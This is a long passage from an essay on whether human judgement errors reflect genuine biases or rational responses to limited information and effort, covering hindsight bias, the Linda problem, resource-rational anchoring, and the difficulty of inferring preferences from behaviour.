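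Savage described something similar when he noticed that he preferred one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When he considered the three preferences together, he found that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The remark suggests either that he had never had the preference or that he lost it by examining it. Economists who believe in latent preferences, which are supposed to exist before anyone asks about them, need it to be true that he never had it.

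An experimenter can look for signs of whether reflection uncovers people's preferences or helps create them by having similar people reflect in different ways. One group could start from Allais's wording and another from Savage's table, and then each group could study the other version too. If the groups end up with similar answers, reflection has probably uncovered preferences they already had. If their final answers depend on where they started, reflection has probably helped create those answers.

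## Systematic error in people who reason well

The doctor who gives every patient the safe drug reasons well, but her choices always depart in the same direction from those she would make with full information. Beliefs can also be systematically wrong without bad reasoning. A person may weigh her evidence perfectly when the evidence is skewed, or stop thinking when further thought isn't worth the time and effort. In both cases, an observer who knows the truth will see a bias.

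### Bad first impressions last longer

Suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are bad. A good one serves a good meal four times in five, and a bad one does so one time in five. If a diner's first meal at a new restaurant is bad, the chance that the restaurant is good falls to 20 per cent by Bayes' rule. She doesn't go back, because an untried restaurant has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If the first meal is good, the chance rises to 80 per cent and she returns. A second good meal raises it to 94 per cent, and a bad second meal lowers it to 50.

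Out of 100 such diners, 50 give up after one meal, 34 have two good meals and 16 have one of each. So 50 think worse of their restaurant than when they started, and only 34 think better of it. Yet each diner believes exactly what her evidence supports. Of the 50 restaurants that diners gave up on, 10 are good, which is the 20 per cent they expected. If everyone had eaten two meals regardless, 34 would have ended up with a lower opinion and 34 with a higher one. The other 16 diners who gave up would have had a good second meal and returned to their original opinion.

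Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that it arises even when people only sample a thing less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. In his example the payoffs average zero. A learner sees two of them, then ten more if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below. A first average of +1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more payoffs, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one more. A learner who averages all the payoffs she has seen will therefore tend to underestimate the true average.

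That learner is naive, because she treats a small sample like a large one. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size. Their beliefs are correct on average, but most of them are still too pessimistic about a typical option. When single payoffs are very noisy, 57.7 per cent think their option is worse than average, although they all know that only half of the options are. The optimists have seen more, so they hold stronger views, which balance those of the more numerous pessimists.

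Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* that skewed judgements can arise in people who process their information perfectly and know how they got it. This requires their search to be "interested", meaning that they care about the outcomes they get while learning. That gives an ordinary diner a reason to avoid a restaurant after a bad meal, but not a food critic whose newspaper pays for two meals everywhere.

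The same result can look like favouritism. Suppose the diner's office has a canteen that is as likely to be good as any restaurant, and she eats there twice whatever the first meal is like. Of 100 people in her position, 34 will end up with a low opinion of the canteen and 50 with a low opinion of the restaurant across town. Le Mens and Denrell offer this as a rational explanation of in-group bias, because we keep meeting members of our own group even after a bad encounter. Konovalova and Le Mens (2020), in *An Information Sampling Explanation for the In-Group Heterogeneity Effect*, similarly explain why people see their own group as more varied than others. People have usually met more members of their own group, and a larger sample tends to show more of the variety.

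All this shows that a fair-minded person could come to underrate outsiders, not that any particular person did. Denrell's example is a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience with one. The hiring figures look the same whether the firm is learning sensibly or its managers are prejudiced. If the firm hired at random for a few years, its opinion of those graduates should improve if it came from sampling, but might not if it came from prejudice. Some evidence suggests that extra contact helps. *Information Sampling, Judgment, and the Environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work showing that evaluations can become more positive when other people bring us back to things we had avoided.

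### Hindsight

Jurors hear evidence about a dangerous stretch of railway and have to judge how likely a derailment seemed beforehand. Those who know that a train did derail give a higher probability than those who don't, and are more likely to find the company negligent. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and nearly all of them regard it as an error, because the accident can't have changed the evidence the company had before it happened.

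The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, accepts that but argues that the juror can still learn something about the evidence from the accident, partly because a juror rarely has all the evidence. A railway worker with twenty years' experience, for example, has seen and heard things that no court summary contains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the juror thinks the company's full evidence pointed to either a 5 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of derailment, and finds the two equally likely. Her best estimate is 17.5 per cent. Then she learns that a train derailed. That was six times as likely if the higher figure was right, so the odds are now six to one in its favour, and her estimate should become

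6/7 × 30 + 1/7 × 5 ≈ 26 per cent.

With the same numbers, the defence fails if she now says 60 per cent. That estimate is an error, because she never thought the evidence could support more than 30 per cent.

Hedden's other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence. Suppose you have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but can't remember which of two ways to write one step of the analysis is correct. One way gives a 0.999 chance of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.001. You think each is equally likely to be right. Then you learn that an exposed person got the cancer. You should now be almost sure that 0.999 was right, and so that the data supported predicting cancer all along.

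A critic could say that a perfect reasoner would never be in this position, because she would know what the data supported without waiting for the outcome. Hedden answers that we already knew people weren't perfect reasoners, so hindsight bias would be a sensible response to a familiar limitation. He also doubts the claim about perfect reasoners, borrowing an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless logician proves a theorem, then learns that her coffee contained a drug that causes subtle errors in reasoning in 99 per cent of people. It would be unreasonable for her to feel certain that she was in the unaffected 1 per cent, even if she was.

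People also misremember their own forecasts. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that anyone who is unsure what she predicted, and who trusts her own judgement, should raise her estimate of her forecast after the event happens. A reader objected that today's news can't change the probability you assigned last week. That's true, but if you have forgotten that probability, the news can still be evidence of what it was. Suppose you think it equally likely that you said 40 or 60 per cent, and your forecasts are usually reliable. After the event happens, the chance that you said 60 is 60 per cent, so your best estimate of your forecast rises from 50 to 52.

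Two points is a small difference. A person who remembers "about 80" or wrote her forecast down does not have this excuse. Hedden concedes that people may overshoot or may be protecting their self-esteem. Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) lists selective recall and motivation among the causes, and Hedden's argument covers neither.

The dispute matters in court because legal scholars have proposed keeping the outcome from jurors or giving the decision to judges or experts. Hedden thinks such measures may make verdicts worse. Whether they do depends on how much jurors overreact to the outcome. An experiment can't measure this just by showing that jurors who know the outcome judge differently from those who don't, because some difference is justified. The experimenter also needs to know how much the jurors could reasonably infer from the accident.

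### Linda the bank teller

The best-known demonstration of irrational belief comes from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then rank statements about her by probability. Between 80 and 90 per cent rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

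The effect isn't in doubt, though it is less clear what people mean by "probable". *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a study of more than 2,000 people, asked one group to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller. Another group rated how probable it was that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The averages were 2.43 and 3.38, and a second round gave nearly the same figures.

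Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them committed the supposed fallacy. The students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imagined person who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Twelve of the 15 gave no mathematical explanation and used ideas such as plausibility or credibility instead. This is a reasonable way to read the question, because listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for what he tells them, and the description of Linda would be pointless if the experimenter wanted a comparison of two sets. In later studies in the paper, people asked for frequencies broke the conjunction rule much less often.

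So some of the 80 to 90 per cent made no mistake, but it is harder to excuse all of them. The psychologist Katya Tentori reviews the later experiments in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so researchers added that as a separate option. Others may take "probable" to mean plausible, so researchers had people bet real money on future events. To prevent misreadings of "and", one study told people that both events had to happen for them to win. Each change lowered the error rate, but the fallacy remained common, and with a suitable story it can still affect more than half of judgements.

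The betting version shows the error most clearly. Someone who bets on "A and B" when she could have bet the same money on "A" has given up some chance of winning and got nothing in return. That is a mistake by the standard of her own goals, and it takes very little thought to see it.

Tentori has a good explanation of why people commit the conjunction fallacy. They seem to judge how strongly the evidence supports a statement instead of how probable the statement is. In one experiment, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. People thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but 83 per cent of those who committed the fallacy chose the statement with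 music lessons, which the violin degree supports. In another study, University College London students judged the strength of evidence more accurately and consistently than they judged probability.

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) suggests that people are guessing, and that a good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. If a friend asked what Linda does now, "she's a bank teller and a feminist" would tell him more than "she's a bank teller." On either account the skill is useful, but it doesn't help someone placing a bet, because the bet pays only if the statement is true.

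### When more thought isn't worth it

The diner could have weighed her pasta or thought harder about it, but either would have taken effort. In a 1967 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage raised the problem of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under the theory of rational choice, she should know the digit because it follows from things she knows. But calculating it would be wasteful if doing so cost more than the prize.

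In 1955, Herbert Simon wanted to replace the perfectly informed chooser of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that living creatures have, an idea he later called bounded rationality. His chooser often "satisfices", meaning she takes the first option that is good enough.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast, and takes the first that qualifies. She may miss an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and end up in a mediocre one at the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if she saw both. But her method was sensible, because comparing every hotel would take all evening. Some writers conclude that the booking was rational because the method was, and the economist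 Frank Knight wrote that it can be rational to be irrational. Thorstad prefers to judge the method and the booking separately.

Satisficing is a rule of thumb, and Simon's account doesn't include a comparison with other ways to use the same time. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths make that comparison in what they call resource-rational analysis. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the central step, which is to count the time and effort of thinking against the person's utility, along with everything else she cares about. The best way to think is then the one that leaves her with the most utility.

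This can explain why people anchor on a number they have just heard. Suppose the diner's plate holds 300 grams of pasta and a friend has guessed 380. She starts from his guess, so her first estimate is 80 grams too high. Each step of thought halves the error, but she dislikes the effort as much as being wrong by 4 grams. After n steps, her total loss is 80/2ⁿ + 4n.

| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Cost of thinking | Total loss |
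|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

She does best to stop after four steps and say 305 grams. A fifth step would reduce her error by 2.5 grams, but the extra effort would be as bad for her as 4 grams of error. If her friend had guessed 220, she would have stopped at 295. Her answers lean towards the first number she heard, so they are biased when compared with the truth, but she couldn't have done better by thinking for more or less time.

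In the most famous anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Stopping early to save effort explains why people didn't get all the way from the wheel's number to the truth, but not why they started from a number they had watched come up at random, when using their own first hunch would have taken no extra effort.

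The effort of thinking can also make early evidence count for too much. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe someone who has to decide between two possibilities and finds it slightly tiring to take in each piece of evidence. Suppose a correct verdict is worth $100 to her, each article she reads points the right way 70 per cent of the time, and the effort of reading one is equivalent to losing $3. If she decides in advance how many to read and goes with the majority, one article gives her $67 on average, three give $69.40 and five give $68.70. She therefore reads three and ignores the rest, however many there are, so she'll look stubborn to someone who has read them all.

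### When a simple rule predicts better

Gerd Gigerenzer thinks simple rules don't always trade accuracy for ease, because sometimes they are more accurate as well as easier. His best-known rule, Take the Best, decides which of two things scores higher, such as which of two German cities is larger, by looking at the most reliable clue first. If one city has a top-division football team and the other doesn't, the rule picks the city with the team and ignores every other clue. In a 1999 study, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared Take the Best with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems. Regression was more accurate on the data used to fit the two methods (77 per cent correct against 75) but less accurate on new data (68 against 71).

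The complicated method does worse because it also fits the chance variation in its sample, which statisticians call overfitting. For example, suppose a host's guests have usual appetites that average 350 grams and typically differ from that by 30, and each guest's appetite varies by about 60 from one evening to the next. If he serves everyone 350 grams, he will typically miss by 67 grams (the square root of 30² + 60²). If he gives each guest what she ate last time, he will typically miss by 85, because that amount reflects the chance variation of one evening more than it reflects how her usual appetite differs from the average.

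If he averaged ten past dinners for each guest, however, he would miss by only 63, which is better than the flat rule. A perfect Bayesian host with one past dinner would give it a weight of one fifth and typically miss by 66. The flat rule is therefore slightly worse than ideal reasoning, but it doesn't require the host to know how much appetites vary.

The example also supports the view, common among Gigerenzer's followers, that no rule is rational everywhere. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that because every heuristic works badly somewhere, a laboratory failure is little evidence of irrationality until someone shows that the heuristic also fails where people actually use it. That standard is fair, but people sometimes use heuristics in hostile settings. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) points out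 that rules for judging whether a source is credible tend to fail systematically when someone designs the information to deceive people.

Critics of simple rules have said that their complexity is hidden, because someone has to work out which clue is most reliable before anyone can use Take the Best. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, reply that people don't always have to learn the order of the clues themselves.

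### Ability and stakes

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found evidence against these defences. In their studies from the late 1990s, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, more often gave the textbook answer to many reasoning problems, including the Linda problem. If that answer only reflected a researcher's odd reading of the question, there would be no obvious reason for these students to give it more often.

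More able students may also be better at guessing what a test wants, so the finding doesn't settle who is right about Linda. It is even weaker evidence against Lieder and Griffiths, because people who find thinking easier should do more of it. In the pasta example, someone who needs 1 unit of effort per step instead of 4 should take six steps and be off by only 1.25 grams.

In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that several biases, including anchoring, were about as strong in students with higher cognitive ability as in others. This result is awkward for the explanation that people stop adjusting away from an anchor because thinking takes effort. If that were so, students who find thinking easier should have been less anchored.

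High stakes raise a similar difficulty for the cost account. A resource-rational bias should shrink as the stakes rise, though it need never vanish. If being wrong mattered four times as much to the diner, she should take six steps instead of four, and her error should fall from 5 grams to 1.25. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring. Cunningham (2013), in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*, says that incentives tend to make biases smaller, but quotes a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth which found that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". The cost account doesn't predict that errors will disappear, so the review is a problem for it only where the bias hardly shrank.

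Cunningham's own explanation is that our intuitions draw on information that we can't get at directly. He compares intuition to a sister who knows the price of every baseball card but can't spot a forgery. She names one price for a whole packet. You can see that its Babe Ruth card is fake, but you don't know how much the card added to her price, so you can't subtract exactly the right amount. You bid too much, however hard you think. If you hear her price two packets that differ only in their fake cards, you know that the fakes explain the whole difference, and you bid the same for both. This fits the finding that many inconsistencies disappear when people judge the options side by side, which the effort of thinking alone doesn't explain.

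### Whether a cost can excuse anything

The most serious objection to resource-rational explanations is that they can justify any behaviour by assuming a suitable cost of thinking. In the pasta example, taking one step and saying 340, which is 40 grams too high, is the diner's best choice if a step costs her between 20 and 40. Repeating her friend's 380 without thinking at all is her best choice if a step costs more than 40. Halpern and Pass leave their measure of the cost abstract so that it can stand for time, memory or the difficulty of finding a good method. That is reasonable in a general theory, but a researcher who chooses the cost after seeing the mistake has not explained the mistake.

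A researcher can avoid this by fixing the cost of thinking first. She could estimate it from one task, such as how long people work on an estimate for a given reward, and use that figure to predict where they will stop in another. In the diner's case, a cost of 4 predicts an error of 5 grams at ordinary stakes and 1.25 grams when the stakes are four times as high. If the error stayed at 5 grams, she could keep the account only by claiming that the cost had also quadrupled, and she would need independent evidence of that.

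Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so a person would have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Thorstad calls this the regress problem. The diner can't calculate that four steps are best unless she already knows how far out she is. It seems more plausible that she has a habit of stopping when her answer has nearly stopped changing, and that the habit works well over the many estimates she makes. A fair test would then compare habits over a range of problems, instead of checking whether she stopped at the right moment on one.

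It also helps if the researcher can work out in advance which shortcut people should use. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* uses machine learning to find the best heuristic for a given set of choices, treating each further moment of deliberation as a decision. If people there use a different shortcut that does worse for the same effort, the explanation has failed.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that people and language models share certain biases because both take in information one piece at a time. It proves that removing these biases exactly would take a number of steps that grows like the factorial of the number of pieces, which for ten pieces is on the order of 3.6 million. This is a good reason not to expect perfection, but it doesn't show that people's actual biases are the best compromise. A partial correction that takes little effort, such as rereading the evidence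 in reverse order, might remove much of the bias. The paper also derives the size of human biases from data on language models. Its formula includes a correction of about 1.2 taken from studies of anchoring, so a match with human anchoring would be weaker evidence than it looks.

People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One proposed reason is that the mind represents most precisely the probabilities it expects to meet most often, but some evidence goes against this. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) estimated both the precision and the expectations in three tasks. Precision was highest near 0 and 1 in all three, but the expectations differed noticeably between tasks and had a similar shape to precision in only one.

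Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, has also been hard to explain as an efficient use of limited mental resources. It might help when resources are scarce, but then it should change with the rewards on offer, and *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) notes that in experiments with people it doesn't always do so. Models that trace biases to mental noise or small samples don't easily produce it either. Researchers could probably fit each of these experiments by assuming that thinking takes a certain amount of time or effort, but they would have to assume a different amount for each one.

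## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Researchers who can assume any cost of thinking can make almost any error look sensible. If they can also assume anything about what a person wants, they can make almost any choice look like an error, or like none. Suppose a diner takes 500 grams of pasta when she has a large plate and 400 when she has a small one. At least three accounts fit:

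- She wants 400 grams, and takes too much on the large plate.
- She wants 500 grams, and takes too little on the small plate.
- She wants a plate that looks full, and gets one both times.

A host who wants to please a diner should serve her 400 grams, 500 grams or a full plate, depending on which she prefers. But all three possible preferences fit every meal she has served herself, and watching more dinners doesn't help much. If she takes 450 grams on a medium plate, she may have taken 50 grams too many, 50 grams too few, or the full plate she wanted.

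Even showing people the weight of their food as they serve it reveals how much they want only if they then take that amount. If the diner took 400 grams on both plates, someone convinced that she wants 500 could say that the scale embarrasses her into taking less. Her meals are consistent with that explanation and with her wanting 400 grams. The embarrassment explanation seems far-fetched for most diners only because of what we already believe about people.

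### Goals and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this point while studying how machines could learn what people want by watching them. In their model, which the earlier table of biases uses, a planner p turns a person's goal R into behaviour. R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. An observer has to work out both p and R from the person's behaviour.

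In the model, the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn by watching her. Even so, for any goal, some planner turns that goal into her behaviour, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever goal it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three extreme pairs of planner and goal that always fit the behaviour.

| Planner | Goal | What the pair implies about her mistakes |
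|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | Whatever she does is worth 1, and everything else 0 | She never makes one |
| Always takes the worst option | Whatever she does is worth −1, and everything else 0 | Every choice she makes is one |
| Ignores the goal | Everything is worth 0 | She can't make one, because nothing matters to her |

A person who always does what best serves her goal behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst, because the two reversals cancel out.

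Some uncertainty about a person's goals is harmless. For example, doubling all her values doesn't change which option she should choose. If she is perfectly rational, an observer can remove other uncertainty by watching her in enough different settings. But if the observer doesn't know how rational she is, the remaining uncertainty matters to which option she should choose, and watching her in more settings doesn't remove it.

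This uncertainty limits how well anyone can help. Suppose a host must serve either 400 or 500 grams, and the guest values one at 1 and the other at −1, but he doesn't know which. If he serves the wrong one, she loses 2, the largest possible loss. If he tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average, whichever she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, in general, every strategy has some possible goal for which the average loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

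### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

A natural objection is that the extreme pairs are contrived and we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists do when they draw a smooth curve through scattered points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for everything the diner would ever do is 10,000 lines long. A program for a planner and a goal that fit her behaviour needs perhaps 5 more lines, which apply one to the other, to produce that behaviour. So no such pair can be shorter than 9,995 lines. But a programmer can write the pair in which she values whatever she does by adding a few lines to the 10,000-line program. The other two extreme pairs are about as short. All three are therefore within a few lines of the shortest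 possible explanation, and favouring simpler explanations can't rule them out.

Behaviour also can't distinguish a sensible account from one that reverses both the goal and the planner. In the sensible account, the diner wants 400 grams and overshoots on large plates. In the reversed account, 400 grams is the meal she wants least, and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives. Both accounts predict the same meals, and the reversed one is barely more complex, since it adds only a couple of minus signs.

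Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is longer than the extreme ones, because it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these shoppers has to include that difference and count it as an error. Whoever judges the shoppers has to decide that it is an error, because the shoppers' behaviour doesn't show this, and judges disagree. In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same actions.

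This is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as a conjecture. A sensible account of the diner's behaviour may be very long, but so is the shortest program that produces that behaviour. Her brain presumably chooses her meals using something like appetites, beliefs and habits, and the shortest program might do the same. If so, the sensible account might be the shortest, because each extreme pair consists of that program plus a few lines. The mirror image would still be almost as short, though, and a host who believed it would serve her the meal she liked least.

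How simple an account is also depends on the programming language used to write it. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is just the symbol "0" and every rival account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies only to languages that can express steps like reversing a sign in a few lines. Ordinary languages can, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

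One objection is that the same argument applies equally well to physics. A physicist could explain every event by a law stating that exactly those events would happen, and we don't conclude that the laws of nature are unknowable. One difference is that a forecaster can often ignore the problem, because all the pairs of preferences and biases predict the same dinners. Someone who only wants to know how much pasta to buy needn't choose between them, but a host who wants to serve the diner what she really wants does.

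### What we assume about each other

We often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we didn't get them from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions.

The essay *Normative assumptions* illustrates such assumptions with a vendor whose customers pay different amounts for the same thing. In one case, they pay more after hearing a high random number. In another, they pay more after a private compliment from the vendor than after a private insult. In the third, the compliment or insult is public. The essay calls the effect of the random number a bias, the effect of the public treatment perfectly rational, and the effect of the private treatment something in between. The change in what people pay could be identical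 in all three cases. We judge them differently because we think it makes sense to care about an insult but not about a random number. To decide whether the diner's larger helping is an error, we similarly have to decide whether a person could sensibly enjoy a full-looking plate.

Asking the diner doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because her answers are also behaviour. Someone who thinks her helpings are biased can think her opinions about them are biased too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

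Looking inside a person's head might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and think she probably will. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read whether she was trying to win or lose. But this works only if the labels in the program mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no labels. A neuroscientist who found a signal that rises whenever a diner fills a large plate would still have to work out whether the signal meant that she wanted more food or that she underestimated how much she had.

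### Using bets to find false beliefs

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, assume that people prefer more money to less, whichever way a coin lands. Under that assumption, a strange bet shows that the person has a false belief.

Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes a woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She can take a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, or one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. If she thought heads and tails were equally likely, she would take the second, because both give her an even chance of $120 and the second pays $5 more otherwise. But she takes the first. After three tails she makes the opposite kind of bet, and before she has seen any flips she chooses sensibly. She seems to be committing the gambler's fallacy, like the man in Tversky and Kahneman's example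 who expects tails after a run of heads.

Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to learn what she wants. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she probably likes oranges more than apples. If we instead assumed that she simply enjoys betting on a change in the coin, we could conclude nothing about her taste in fruit.

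Kőszegi and Rabin also describe how to measure a belief exactly. An experimenter draws a number r between 0 and 1. A bet on tails wins $1 with probability 1 − r if tails comes up, and a bet on heads wins $1 with probability r if heads comes up. If a person thinks tails has probability q, her chance of winning is q(1 − r) if she bets on tails and (1 − q)r if she bets on heads. The two chances are equal when r = q, so the value of r at which she switches from tails to heads equals her belief.

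A diner might serve herself 500 grams of food on a large plate and about 400 grams on a small one. An experimenter could offer her a small prize for guessing whether each helping weighs more or less than 450 grams. If she is wrong about the large plate and right about the small one, she probably wanted about 400 grams both times and misjudged the large helping. If she is right about both, she might like full plates, or she might know that 500 grams is too much and be unable to resist it. Her guesses can show what she believes about the food, but not which of these two explanations is true.

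No choice can prove the method's assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary economics has the same problem. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death could, strictly speaking, still be happiest having the death forced on her, because nobody can observe her choosing to have no choice. Economists rule this out by common sense, and Kőszegi and Rabin want to use common sense about mistakes too. This is a good reply to economists who refuse to talk about mistakes, though common sense is a much better guide to cake and coin flips than to how much pasta a person should eat.

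Two theories of the same mistake can also lead to opposite advice. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may be too weak under pain to carry out a settled wish, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Her behaviour shows that her prediction was wrong, but not which of the two choices to respect.

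Kőszegi and Rabin assume that hungry people correctly understand what food is worth to a hungry person. Among the office workers who ordered snacks a week ahead, the hungry ones would then be the better judges of a late-afternoon snack. But Kőszegi and Rabin allow that people who consume impulsively may see their own preferences more clearly once the impulse has passed. So the researcher has to decide in advance whether eating a Mars bar is more like satisfying hunger or giving in to an impulse.

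The method also fails when a person already has money at stake. An investor whose savings are in shares might bet that the market will fall, even if she thinks a fall is unlikely, because she would need the money more if it did.

### Trusting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for people without working out what they believe or want. They separate the options a person has from the circumstances in which she chooses, such as the time of day or which option is the default. They count one option as better than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances.

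The diner took 400 grams of pasta with one plate and 500 with the other, though she could have taken as much as she liked with either, so we cannot rank one amount above the other from her choices. But if she never takes 700 grams when she could have less, we can rank both amounts above 700, and a host who gave her 700 would be giving her too much.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their comparisons never form a cycle, however inconsistent the person's choices are. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. With all three available, she would have to choose one, but she could never choose any of them, because each loses to another available option. So a trader who offered her only swaps to options that beat the one she had could never lead her back to the option she started with.

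The method depends on how an observer separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, which was also the difficulty with Joe's cake at the front of the counter. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when someone else makes the choice. A car's colour stays the same, so it is part of the option, but the moment of choosing can change, so it is a circumstance.

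This test gives no clear answer for plates. A plate looks just as full when the host fills it, so its full look could be part of the meal, in which case the diner's choices don't conflict. If the full look is only a circumstance of the choice, they do. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people will draw the line in different places, and say that their method at least shows where a disagreement comes from. That is useful, but the disagreement here is still about whether she wants a full plate, which was our original question.

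Bernheim and Rangel also allow an observer to discard choices a person made without properly understanding her options. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before crossing the road and step in front of traffic coming from the right, though they don't want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore these choices and look at what the same people do when they notice the traffic. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under better ones.

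An observer can use evidence other than choices to decide which conditions are suspect, such as tests of what the person knew or whether she could see. Suppose a diner serves herself 500 grams on a large plate and 400 on a small one. If she bet that the 500 grams weighed less than 450, the observer could discard her choice on the large plate, which leaves 400. If she misjudged the small plate instead, he could discard that choice, which leaves 500. This method works well for misjudgements, but it helps much less with a diner who sees exactly how much she has taken and regrets it the next morning, because she understood her options both when she ate and when she regretted it.

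Some people would let the diner decide which of her choices to discard. Bernheim and Rangel object that this decision is just another choice, made at a particular time and in particular circumstances. If she chooses in the morning to disregard what she does at dinner, an observer has no obvious reason to trust the morning choice more. He could ask her to choose between the two, but the same question would arise about that choice, and so on without end. Bernheim and Rangel don't think that choices alone can justify treating any of these decisions as final.

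Because the method is so cautious, it often leaves options unranked. An observer can rank more of them by discarding more of the observed choices, but then relies more on his own view of what counts as understanding.

### Inferring goals and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, estimate a person's goals and errors at the same time. They decide in advance which errors to allow for, namely false beliefs, random slips and a pull towards immediate rewards. They program a computer with many imaginary people, each with her own tastes, beliefs and degree of impatience. The computer then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them the real person most probably resembles, given how that person behaved.

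In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures how impatient she is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1, the café is worth 16 and the doughnuts 10. When she sets out, the café is five steps away and the shop three, so they feel worth 16/6 ≈ 2.7 and 10/4 = 2.5, and she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts feel worth 10 and the café, now two steps away, only 16/3 ≈ 5.3. A person who foresaw this change might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

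Evans and colleagues then considered someone who went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took a longer route to the café on a third. Although she visited the doughnut shop more often, their model gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Under a model without impatience, the inferred preference was for doughnuts, and the detour could only be explained as a random slip.

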